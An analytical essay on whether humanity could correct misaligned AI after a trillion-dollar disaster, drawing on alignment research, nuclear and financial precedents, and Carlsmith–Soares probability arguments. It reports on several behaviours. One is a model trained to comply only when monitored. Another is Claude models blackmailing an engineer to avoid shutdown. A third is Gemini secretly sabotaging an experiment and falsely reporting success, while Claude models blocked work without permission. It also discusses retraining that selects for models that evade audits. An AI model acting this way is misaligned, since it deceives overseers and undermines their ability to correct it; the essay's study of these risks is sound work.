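Retraining could widen the difference between how a system behaves when people are watching and when they are not. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training, but the researchers had taught the model that behaviour directly. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues examined whether a similar pattern could develop without anyone demonstrating it in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026).

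Researchers trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible, to treat rules as a means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. Then they gave it company rules that made it less helpful. In one case, a sales playbook required it to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. A file on the computer showed whether anyone was reviewing the session. The researchers rewarded the model for following the rules, but ran this training only in sessions that the file marked as monitored.

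The table shows how much more often the model followed each rule when it was monitored than when it was not, in percentage points.

| Company rule | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Push the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Skip code checks for users on the free plan | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 | 43 |

A model that always followed the rules would have earned the same reward as one that followed them only under review, so the training did not favour the first. In one sales session before this training, the model reasoned that future customers would get no help if a reviewer took it out of service.

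The researchers chose the model's traits because they expected them to lead to this behaviour. In two of the three settings, a comparison model without those traits developed no such gap from the same training. The training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had already begun to close. The habit also did not spread to every kind of misbehaviour. In a separate test, the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. It misrepresented the recommendation 13% of the time before the training and between 4.5% and 11% of the time afterwards.

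The result is therefore a warning about one way of retraining. Developers could partly avoid the problem by also grading sessions that look unmonitored to the model. That would be harder if a model could tell sessions that are really unmonitored from ones staged to look that way.

### Training that acts on the cause

In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this fault.

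The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation. Across three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

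Training on scenarios very similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. It mostly made the tests less useful for finding misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

When the researchers looked for the cause, they considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it had spread from training on other tasks, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

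The best new training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests. Even so, a model trained on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and it did better on a broader audit. Fictional stories about AIs behaving well also helped, and in a smaller model the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

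I find the audit results more encouraging than the near-zero blackmail rate, because they show improvement in situations that the training did not imitate. They suggest that developers can sometimes find a cause and act on it, at least in present systems. But Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it. They also could not rule out dangerous behaviour that their tests missed.

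*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports tests for such behaviour in new simulated situations. In one, an AI agent at a research lab had objected to an experiment and had the access to interfere with it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Five Claude models, all released after Anthropic had improved its training, never secretly sabotaged the experiment in 100 runs overall, but in 39 of those runs they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team.

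This result is better than it may sound, because openly overriding people is much easier to correct than secret sabotage. But it does not show that Anthropic's new training prevented secret sabotage, since OpenAI's models did not secretly sabotage the work either. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour, and had developed this one mainly with two of the models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Lynch and colleagues note, citing work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

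### Going back and trying again

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers return to an earlier stage of training rather than train on top of a faulty system. They would audit a model in many ways during fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it behaves. If an audit turned up a warning sign, they would look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning to a point before the problem, change the training and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, then monitor the model after release and start the process again if new ones appeared.

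The insecure-code experiment shows why rewinding to an earlier version of a model can work better than adding more training. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even with the Python instruction. A developer who knew that the insecure code had caused the misalignment could return to that version and leave the code out of further training. Rewinding helps less when the cause lies earlier in training. Part of the cause of the blackmail seems to have been in Claude's initial training on human writing, which comes before fine-tuning.

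A disaster would also give developers much better evidence than most tests do. They could recreate the situation that led to it and run saved versions of the system from different stages of training to see when the dangerous behaviour first appeared. That could narrow the search from the whole of training to a few weeks. Recreating the same situation would also help them check whether a new version had really changed.

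The essay hypothesizes that this process would probably end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model with no remaining warning signs would very likely be aligned. But repeated attempts also select for models that can get past the audits. Anthropic suggests that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three kinds of audit, a misaligned model could pass after a handful of attempts.

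A model that passes is more likely to be aligned if the training works more often. The table shows the probability that the first model to pass is misaligned, assuming that aligned models always pass and that the attempts are independent.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | If 1% of misaligned models pass | If 10% of misaligned models pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
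| 1% | 50% | 91% |

Audits that catch 99% of misaligned models are reliable if half of all retraining attempts succeed, but if only one in a hundred succeeds, a model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Developers would not know their success rate, though a long run of failures would suggest it was low. At one success in a hundred, they would need about 50 attempts on average before any model passed these audits.

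Real attempts would not be independent. Developers who understood each failure would be more likely to succeed on the next attempt, and they would move up the table. But if they only adjusted the training until a particular audit stopped detecting a problem, they would make it easier for misaligned models to pass. In Anthropic's blackmail case, the first method came close to doing this, and the researchers could tell because they had kept other audits separate from the training.

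According to the essay, developers should respond to a warning sign by retraining the system unless the warning also casts doubt on their audits. A trillion-dollar disaster, unlike an ordinary warning sign, would plainly cast that doubt if the system had passed every audit beforehand. Developers would have to find out why the audits had failed before trusting them to approve a replacement, and they could not rely on the answers of a system that had already deceived them.

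The proposal is also meant for systems about as capable as a human expert. Anthropic expects it to become less reliable with systems that reason much better than people, since these would be harder to align and might get past the audits in ways no human tester had thought of. An APS system could be of either kind, since it need not outperform people at everything.

### Whether developers would settle for a quiet system

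A developer could know all this and still choose the quick repair. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares imagined developers discovering that an AI system was planning to kill everyone. He predicted that they would retrain it until it no longer seemed to be. Safety researchers would warn that the retraining had removed only the signs that shallow tests could detect, but the developers would go ahead anyway.

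Soares expected the people who objected to have little influence within the company, and everyone else to be under strong pressure to convince themselves that things looked fine. Or the developers might release a system they knew was unsafe because they also knew a government was already using a copy recklessly, and they thought releasing their own version was the smaller risk.

Carlsmith thought something like this might happen, but he expected "a substantially bigger freak-out" in a case this blatant. He said the reaction would also depend on how companies were racing each other. He found the example of the reckless government easy to imagine.

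They also disagreed about how hard the repair would be. Soares doubted that developers could align a highly capable system before someone else deployed one. Carlsmith expected developers to have years of useful experience with earlier systems by then. He also saw some chance that alignment would be fairly easy, because AI systems might do what people train them to do.

A trillion-dollar disaster with an obvious cause would be closer to Carlsmith's blatant case, so I expect a strong first reaction. But the decision to redeploy would come months later, when the retrained system had been passing its tests and no longer showed any blatant problems. Soares's prediction seems more plausible at that point.

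The blackmail case gives each of them some support. Anthropic's researchers recognised that they were treating a symptom and kept working until they found something better. In the meantime, the company released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had received some of the narrower training. The stakes of that choice were low because the blackmail had happened only in fictional tests. After a real disaster, a developer would have much more reason to wait for a proper fix, but it would also lose customers every week to any competitor still allowed to operate.

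## Restricting further development and use

A developer will find it easier to wait for a proper fix if its competitors have to wait too. But fixing or removing one system would not prevent a second disaster, because the research, chips and engineers that produced the system would remain, and other companies and governments might already be training something similar. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, later ones will probably have the same kind of fault.

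Carlsmith thought an adequate response would have to change at least one of three conditions behind the disaster: the difficulty of building aligned systems, the strong incentives to use misaligned ones, and the large number of developers in a position to take the risk. Restrictions can weaken the incentives and reduce the number of developers while researchers work on alignment.

He wrote that nearly all the careful developers in the world might at some point know that existing systems were prone to seek power, and people might use them anyway. He compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021. He noted that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace, which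 should make it easier to act on.

### What a restriction would have to do

A restriction has to cover the systems that could cause the next disaster. Suppose one company's AI agent takes over a payment network. If the government bans that model, the company can release a similar one under a new name. If the government bans AI agents from payment networks, similar agents will keep running ports and hospitals. A ban on all advanced AI would cover the dangerous systems, but it would also block tools that could help with defence and alignment, and far more people would demand exemptions.

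Stix and colleagues propose limiting what deployed AI systems can do. Operators would remove any tool or connection a system doesn't need for its task, and give it only the permissions it needs to work. Businesses would probably accept this more readily than a ban, because they could keep using their AI. But it would depend on thousands of operators following the rules, and it would not by itself stop a developer from training a more dangerous system.

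The restriction also has to bind most of the developers who could build a successor, including those in other countries. Suppose there are 20 of them, and each has a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous system in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 33% a year. If governments stop 18 of them, the chance falls to 4%. But the remaining two may be the least cautious, and they have more to gain once the others have stopped. If each of them has a 10% chance, the yearly risk is 19%, so stopping 90% of developers would remove less than half of the risk.

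Finally, the restriction has to last until people know how to build safe versions, and dangerous versions may get cheaper in the meantime. Suppose that training one costs $10 billion at the time of the disaster, and that better methods and chips halve the cost every year. The cost would fall to about $310 million after five years and $10 million after ten, when thousands of organisations could afford it rather than a few. Inspectors would eventually have to watch many ordinary data centres instead of a few enormous ones. Limits on research and chip production could slow the fall in cost, but they would make the restriction broader and harder to defend.

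Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, an ordinary malfunction could still cause people to lose control of a powerful system. They would therefore keep some limits in place indefinitely, along with monitoring and emergency plans.

### Profit, liability and the alignment tax

Useful systems are hard to ban. Carlsmith imagined scientists engineering chimpanzees that were smarter than people and would design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Even people who knew the chimpanzees might seize power would find it hard to avoid using them during a pandemic, or while a rival was using similar ones to get ahead. After an AI disaster, hospitals, armies and banks could each make a good case for an exemption. The most useful systems would often be the most capable ones, so the exemptions could undo much of the restriction.

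Profit also gives companies a reason to evade the rules, especially if other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose a company expects to make $20 billion by releasing a system with a 3% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $30 billion. But if the company is worth $300 billion and cannot lose more than that, its expected loss is $9 billion, leaving it an expected gain of $11 billion. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $22 billion to make the release unprofitable. A government could have similar incentives if it expected most of the damage to happen abroad.

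The alignment tax is the extra time or money, or the lost capability, that comes with building a system safely. If safe versions take 20% longer to develop, a developer that builds them will be a year behind an unrestricted competitor after six years. This delay is tolerable as long as everyone follows the same rule, but the reward for breaking it grows every year. Carlsmith pointed out that the tax also handicaps people using aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI. Governments would have to keep enforcing the restriction until the tax was small enough that developers would choose safe versions anyway.

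These pressures do not always prevent restraint. Carlsmith noted that drug companies also compete to be first, but that regulation, liability and the market may have kept them from competing by cutting safety. People have also avoided human cloning, and nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Neither is a close match for AI. Cloning people offers little profit, and nuclear weapons require rare materials and specialised plants, whereas a trained AI model is a file that is easy to copy. Training the largest models is more like building nuclear weapons, because it requires huge numbers of advanced chips that few factories can make.

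### Whether larger losses bring stronger restrictions

Governments have not responded to past disasters in close proportion to the damage, so even a trillion-dollar loss might not lead to strong action.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effects on health. But *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that American support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, while opposition rose from about 30% to 45%.

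Earlier American nuclear accidents had attracted much less attention, although some killed people. The essay attributes the difference partly to timing. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The plant's spokesmen also gave reassurances that they later had to take back.

The Three Mile Island accident did less to stop nuclear power than this reaction suggests. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, nobody started building a new American reactor between 1977 and 2013, so the halt began two years before the accident. Utilities cancelled more than 120 orders, and Visualizing Energy's *Watch the History of Nuclear Power in the U.S* lists rising costs, long delays and weak demand for electricity among the causes. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on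 energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) compared 31 countries and found that the accident did not reduce construction starts worldwide.

Public alarm also did not guarantee good regulation. The NRC says the changes that followed, including better operator training and inspectors based at every plant, made reactors significantly safer, but it is judging its own work. According to internal NRC reports cited in the Forum essay, the agency often failed to inspect plants and lacked the knowledge to see what needed fixing. The essay gives more credit to the industry's efforts to police itself. Regulators of advanced AI would need even scarcer expertise, much of which is at the companies they would regulate.

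The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine was much worse. The WHO's *Chernobyl* reported that by mid-2005, investigators had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to its radiation, but estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from 4,000 to 90,000. GreenFacts cites government estimates from the 1990s that put the economic cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. Belarus alone estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years.

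Csereklyei found that Chernobyl reduced reactor construction worldwide. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found an immediate and lasting fall in the growth of nuclear power after the accident, mainly in democracies. Italy halted its nuclear programme in 1987 after a referendum, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*.

Even so, countries' responses did not match how badly the disaster had affected them. The Forum essay reports that the strength of public reactions across Europe was unrelated to the harm from radiation. Ukraine later got more than half of its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute. GZERO Media (2026) noted that worldwide nuclear capacity also kept growing, though more slowly.

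Organised opponents help explain the difference. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates after Chernobyl, and Makarin and colleagues found that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power more often, but spoke no more often about other safety issues. The accident had given a rival industry a chance to fight nuclear power. Nuclear power was about as popular in France as in Germany, but its French opponents had no political party or broad coalition behind them and failed to stop new plants.

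After an AI disaster, it is hard to see which industry would benefit from restrictions on AI as coal benefited from restrictions on nuclear power. Many companies would want compensation, but most would also be using AI. Large AI developers might support rules that kept out smaller competitors, which could reduce the number of developers without making the remaining ones safer.

Restrictions on new technology can also keep older, more dangerous versions in use. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept running reactors past their planned retirement dates, and that these older plants were more likely to have accidents. A ban on training new AI models could similarly leave businesses dependent on models with known faults, unless it also required them to stop using those models.

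The 2008 financial crisis cost far more than Chernobyl. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (US Government Accountability Office, 2013) cites studies suggesting that lost output could range from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. Congress responded with the Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the supervision of large banks but left them in business. In May 2018, less than eight years later, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, failed in 2023, and a Federal Reserve review partly blamed the looser approach.

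American road crashes show how much damage people will accept from something useful. *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, estimates that crashes that year killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and cost the country $340 billion. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the total came to nearly $1.4 trillion when the agency added a value for lost quality of life. At that rate, American road crashes do a trillion dollars of damage about every nine months. Governments require seat belts, airbags and driving licences, but they don't consider banning cars.

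| Case | Estimated loss | Could people do without it? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No detectable health effects | Yes, by burning coal and gas | Stricter safety rules |
| Chernobyl | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, by burning coal and gas | A lasting slowdown in reactor building, mainly in democracies |
| 2008 financial crisis | A few trillion to over $10 trillion | Not without banks of some kind | Tighter rules, partly loosened within eight years |
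| US road crashes in 2019 | $340 billion, or nearly $1.4 trillion including quality of life | Not for most journeys | Gradual safety improvements |

The strongest reaction against a technology followed a smaller loss than that of the financial crisis, in places where people had a substitute and an industry ready to supply it. Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, and the size of a disaster does seem to matter within the same technology, since Chernobyl had a worldwide effect and Three Mile Island did not. But by the time APS systems exist, AI may be harder to replace than nuclear power was in 1986, and more like banking or driving. The likely response would then be rules that make AI safer while leaving it in use.

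A government can reasonably tolerate regular damage from car crashes, because crashes this year do not make cars more dangerous next year. But misaligned AI systems could use what they gained in one disaster to cause a larger one. If a government tolerated their damage in the same way, that damage might double every few months.

Past restrictions also suggest how long a response might last. In an earlier version of the nuclear study, Csereklyei found that Chernobyl's effect eventually wore off in some regions. Even the Dodd–Frank rules would have lasted long enough if alignment took five years of work, but not if it took twenty. The reaction to Chernobyl might have lasted twenty years only in some places.

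### Covid-19 and the argument about competence

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicted that the world would waste it. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research worldwide, which includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly. He thought this research had doubtful benefits, huge risks and only a handful of academics defending it. If governments would not ban it even after Covid, he argued, they were unlikely to restrain AI, which would have obvious benefits and enormous businesses behind it.

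Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", and Soares has so far been right that there would be no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. In May 2025, a US executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, but it did not bind other countries. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory, and the pandemic was therefore not clear evidence against this research. If investigators showed that a misaligned AI had caused a trillion-dollar disaster, the case for restricting similar systems would be much more direct.

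Carlsmith pointed instead to the strong reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In his example of a rogue AI that kills 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb any nation that built a large enough computing cluster. He did not expect people to conclude that the AI just needed to be smarter. Soares conceded that such a disaster might overcome the usual resistance, but thought AI was very unlikely to do that much damage without killing everyone.

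Threats of force could deter the holdouts who are hardest to reach by other means. They would work best while dangerous systems still required large, visible clusters, and against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the example involves 50 million deaths. At the $10 million per death that US agencies commonly use, that amounts to $500 trillion, or 500 times the threshold, so the example is weak evidence about disasters that barely meet the damage condition. People who would go to war over 50 million deaths might respond to a trillion dollars of theft with new banking rules.

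### A moratorium after a frightening failure

Aschenbrenner expected a much smaller disaster to lead to the moratorium he imagined, during which people would use narrower AI tools to solve alignment. He thought societies were generally far too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, regulators halted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of extremely rare side effects, while a more infectious variant was spreading. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to speed up vaccine trials, although he thought this could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more, and the first country to do it would have gained a large advantage.

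This is good evidence that competition does not always defeat caution. But vaccine developers already needed permission from regulators, so caution required no new law. When American regulators became worried about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021, they could pause its use immediately. Unless governments had set up a similar system for AI before the disaster, officials would have to create the power to stop development while companies argued against it.

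Carlsmith agreed that human caution could help, but offered gain-of-function research as an example of people not being cautious. He thought a global moratorium would require a great deal of international cooperation, because AI would be a broad and profitable industry that also brought military and political power.

He also questioned whether the permitted tools would be good enough. Systems that can plan and understand power may be much more useful for science, strategy and persuasion than narrow tools. If so, a country that obeyed the moratorium would fall further and further behind one that secretly broke it. Aschenbrenner's plan could still work if narrow tools were good enough at alignment research, even if they were worse than the banned systems at everything else. The moratorium would only have to last until the research was finished, but nobody could say in advance how long that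 would take.

### Laws and proposals in late 2026

Governments could build on current laws. California's SB 53 sets a $1 billion threshold for financial losses, a thousandth of the damage condition, but a developer whose system passes it only has to file a report and can go on training new models. Stix and colleagues also describe a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely a loss of control is. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict general-purpose models in the EU market or withdraw them from it, but a developer elsewhere could still train a successor and sell it outside the EU.

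In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If a disaster later persuaded governments to slow AI development, these tools could save them months of work on enforcement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific rules that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

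The power to block training would do more than SB 53 to prevent a dangerous successor, because officials could act before the system existed. But an American law would not bind developers in China. And 60 to 90 days would be enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not to solve alignment. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

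Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay, presumably because other developers would carry on. Restricting only one company, even a leading one, therefore does little to postpone dangerous capabilities.

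### What reactions to small incidents can show

The AI incidents of 2026 led to hearings, investigations and proposals, but no general halt to development. This is weak evidence that governments would also fail to act after a trillion-dollar disaster, because even a government that would act decisively after a huge loss has little reason to halt a major industry over a break-in that cost a few million dollars.

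As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a responsive government would impose strict limits after 5% of small incidents, and an unresponsive one after 1%. If both kinds seemed equally likely at first, one small incident that passed without strict limits should raise the probability of an unresponsive government only from 50% to 51%. Fifty such incidents would raise it to 89% if they were independent evidence, but they would not be, because the government would probably ignore most of them for the same reason.

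Strong reactions to small incidents are also weak evidence of how governments would react to a large disaster. The United States got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours in June 2026, but customers could switch to others. A much larger disaster would cause more fear and anger, but the decision to restrict AI would also be harder, since AI would probably be doing far more of the world's work by then. Either effect could easily outweigh the other.

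Small incidents could matter mainly because of the institutions governments create in response. If a modest break-in led a government to require licences for training advanced models, officials could suspend those licences within days of a trillion-dollar disaster. Without such a system, they might have to wait for new legislation, which can be slow. Congress took 22 months to pass Dodd–Frank after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

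## Whether the condition makes failure more or less likely

A government that already licensed advanced AI might prevent a trillion-dollar disaster altogether. Such a disaster is therefore more likely in a world that prepared badly, and people who prepared badly may also respond badly. But the disaster could frighten them into measures they had always rejected.

Hospitals offer a familiar version of this puzzle. Patients in intensive care are much more likely to die than people in general. Their admission shows that they are seriously ill, but it also means that doctors will treat them, which improves their chances. Nobody infers from the death rate that intensive care is dangerous. Three similar questions arise about the correction premise:

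- Is humanity more likely to lose control permanently in worlds with the damage than it is overall?
- What does the damage reveal about the world where it happens?
- What does the damage cause people and AI systems to do?

### Failure with the damage and failure overall

Permanent disempowerment is more likely given the damage than it is overall, almost by definition. AI systems could hardly disempower nearly all humans without doing a trillion dollars of damage, so nearly all the worlds where humanity loses control are worlds with the damage. If all of them are, then:

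chance of disempowerment given the damage = overall chance of disempowerment / chance of the damage

By Carlsmith's estimates, if the first three premises are true, the chance of trillion-dollar damage is 65% and the chance of disempowerment is 26%. Dividing 26 by 65 gives his 40% chance of disempowerment given the damage. The increase from 26% to 40% comes entirely from excluding cases where the damage never happens, so it doesn't show whether the damage helps or hinders correction.

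The word "almost" is there because AI systems could gain power peacefully, by being useful. These cases would reverse the comparison only if peaceful disempowerment happened in more than 40% of the worlds without the damage.

The formula also means that a person's estimate for the correction premise is hard to interpret without their estimate for the damage. Someone who agrees with the 26% is as worried as Carlsmith overall, but they could sound much more pessimistic than he does about correction. If they gave the damage only a 30% chance, they would have to think that correction fails 87% of the time.

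### What the damage reveals

One reason Carlsmith doubted whether the damage would happen was that the systems might have limited abilities or only short-term goals. Another was that people might heed earlier warnings and avoid such an expensive mistake. If the damage happens anyway, the same people and institutions that failed to prevent it would have to carry out the correction.

The selection effect is that trillion-dollar AI disasters happen more often in worlds that were already bad at preventing them, so if one happens, that is evidence that we are in such a world.

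An invented example shows how large the effect could be. It has 200 possible worlds where the first three premises are true. In 100 responsive worlds, governments and companies usually act on warnings, and in 100 unresponsive worlds they usually don't. The damage occurs in 40 of the responsive worlds and 90 of the unresponsive ones. Among the worlds with damage, correction fails in 20% of the responsive ones and 60% of the unresponsive ones, assuming for now that the shock of the disaster changes nobody's behaviour.

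| | Responsive | Unresponsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Worlds with the damage | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Worlds where correction then fails | 8 | 54 | 62 |

The damage occurs in 130 of the 200 worlds, which matches Carlsmith's 65%. Of those 130 worlds, 90 (69%) are unresponsive. Correction fails in 62 of the 130, or about 48%. Someone who ignored the selection effect would treat the two kinds of world as equally likely after the damage and estimate 40%, the average of 20% and 60%.

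Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds of an unresponsive world start at 1 to 1. The damage is 2.25 times as likely in an unresponsive world (90% versus 40%), so the odds become 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

The selection effect is larger if responsive worlds are very good at preventing damage. If only five of the 100 responsive worlds had a trillion-dollar disaster, a disaster would mean a 95% chance of being in an unresponsive world, and the failure rate would rise to 58%. If both kinds of world had disasters equally often, a disaster would not change the probability of being in either kind. The selection effect can't raise the failure rate above 60%, which is the rate in unresponsive worlds.

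Adding these eight percentage points to Carlsmith's 40% would be a mistake, because his estimate already assumes that the damage has happened. His remark that things would be "looking dire" suggests that he made some allowance for what the damage reveals, though it is harder to know whether he allowed enough.

The damage could also be evidence of conditions that make correction easier. Overconfident AI systems tend to act early and fail, while patient ones may wait past 2070. Suppose the damage occurs in 80% of worlds with overconfident systems, and correction then fails in 20% of those cases. With patient systems, suppose the damage occurs in 50% of worlds and correction then fails in 60% of cases. If the two kinds of world were equally likely at first, the damage would raise the probability of overconfident systems to 62%. The probability that correction fails would then be 35%, compared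 with 40% if this evidence were ignored.

The damage condition includes takeovers in which humans lose within days. If these make up a quarter of trillion-dollar disasters, Carlsmith's 40% estimate for failed correction implies that correction fails in only 20% of the rest. People who are still debating how to respond a month after the disaster are therefore probably in one of the more hopeful cases, unless a slower takeover is already under way.

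### What the damage causes

Now suppose the disaster frightens people enough to reduce the failure rate from 20% to 10% in responsive worlds and from 60% to 50% in unresponsive ones. Correction then fails in 49 of the 130 worlds with the damage, or about 38%. The shock slightly more than cancels the selection effect, since an average reduction of about eight percentage points would have been enough.

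The failure rate also depends on which governments the disaster changes. Suppose responsive governments learn so much from it that correction never fails there, while unresponsive governments ignore it as they ignored earlier warnings. Correction still fails in 54 of the 130 worlds with the damage, or 42%, because most of those worlds have unresponsive governments. To lower the rate further, the disaster would have to change governments that did not respond to smaller ones.

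A trillion-dollar loss might make correction more likely, since Carlsmith could imagine large-scale bans after a frightening enough failure. But the disaster could also make correction harder, by weakening governments or by giving other misaligned systems a reason to stop cooperating. If the disaster raised the failure rate by five percentage points in both kinds of world, the overall rate would be 53%.

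The last column of the table shows the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 if Carlsmith's other five credences stay the same.

| Assumption | Correction fails | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for what the damage reveals or causes | 40% | 5.1% |
| Selection effect only | 48% | 6.1% |
| Selection effect, and the shock helps everywhere | 38% | 4.8% |
| Selection effect, and the shock helps only responsive worlds | 42% | 5.3% |
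| Selection effect, and the disaster weakens the response | 53% | 6.8% |

These assumptions change the total by only two percentage points, which is less than Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood. A larger change would require more extreme assumptions about how the world works.

### Two reviewers with opposite answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Two anonymous reviewers gave almost opposite answers about the damage and what would follow it.

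| | Damage | Correction fails after the damage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer on an AI research team | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Academic computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Below 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |

The engineer was optimistic that warning shots and the reactions to them would prevent very damaging failures. The engineer also found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because many more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. Both points help explain the 10%. The 90% would make sense if the engineer thought a disaster could happen only in a world where these safeguards had failed, which would be a strong selection effect. This explanation is a guess, because the engineer's objections are about preventing the damage.

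The computer scientist suggested that people misusing AI might cause the warning shots and the corrections that follow. If criminals had already caused serious harm with AI, governments might have built defences that also worked against misaligned systems. This could explain some confidence in correction, but not a probability far below 1%. The computer scientist was also hesitant about the definition of APS systems, and may have been picturing different systems from those Carlsmith meant.

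The engineer looks more than twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the correction premise alone. But the engineer's overall risk estimate was 2%, less than half of Carlsmith's 5%, mostly because the engineer thought the damage was so unlikely.

Nine other reviewers gave a probability for each premise, and most were either optimistic about both or pessimistic about both. The four who thought the damage was at least 80% likely gave an average 75% chance that correction would fail if the damage occurred, compared with 33% among the other five.

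This pattern allows a rough estimate of the selection effect from real opinions instead of invented worlds. Suppose the first three premises have come true and someone trusts all nine reviewers equally. Their estimates for the correction premise average 52%. If the damage happens, the reviewers who thought it more likely deserve more trust. Weighting each reviewer's estimate by the probability they gave the damage raises the average to 59%.

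Adding the two anonymous reviewers almost removes the effect. If the computer scientist's answers count as 80% and 0.5%, the simple average for all 11 is 50% and the weighted average is 53%. Eleven reviewers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the calculation shows that the effect depends on which theories of the world people take seriously.

### The multi-stage fallacy

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that splitting the risk into six premises had made Carlsmith's total much too low. He called this the multi-stage fallacy. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, they give each one a probability of around 50%. With *n* steps, the total then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ:

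- Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.
- Three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worried that it reflected the format of the argument more than the evidence.

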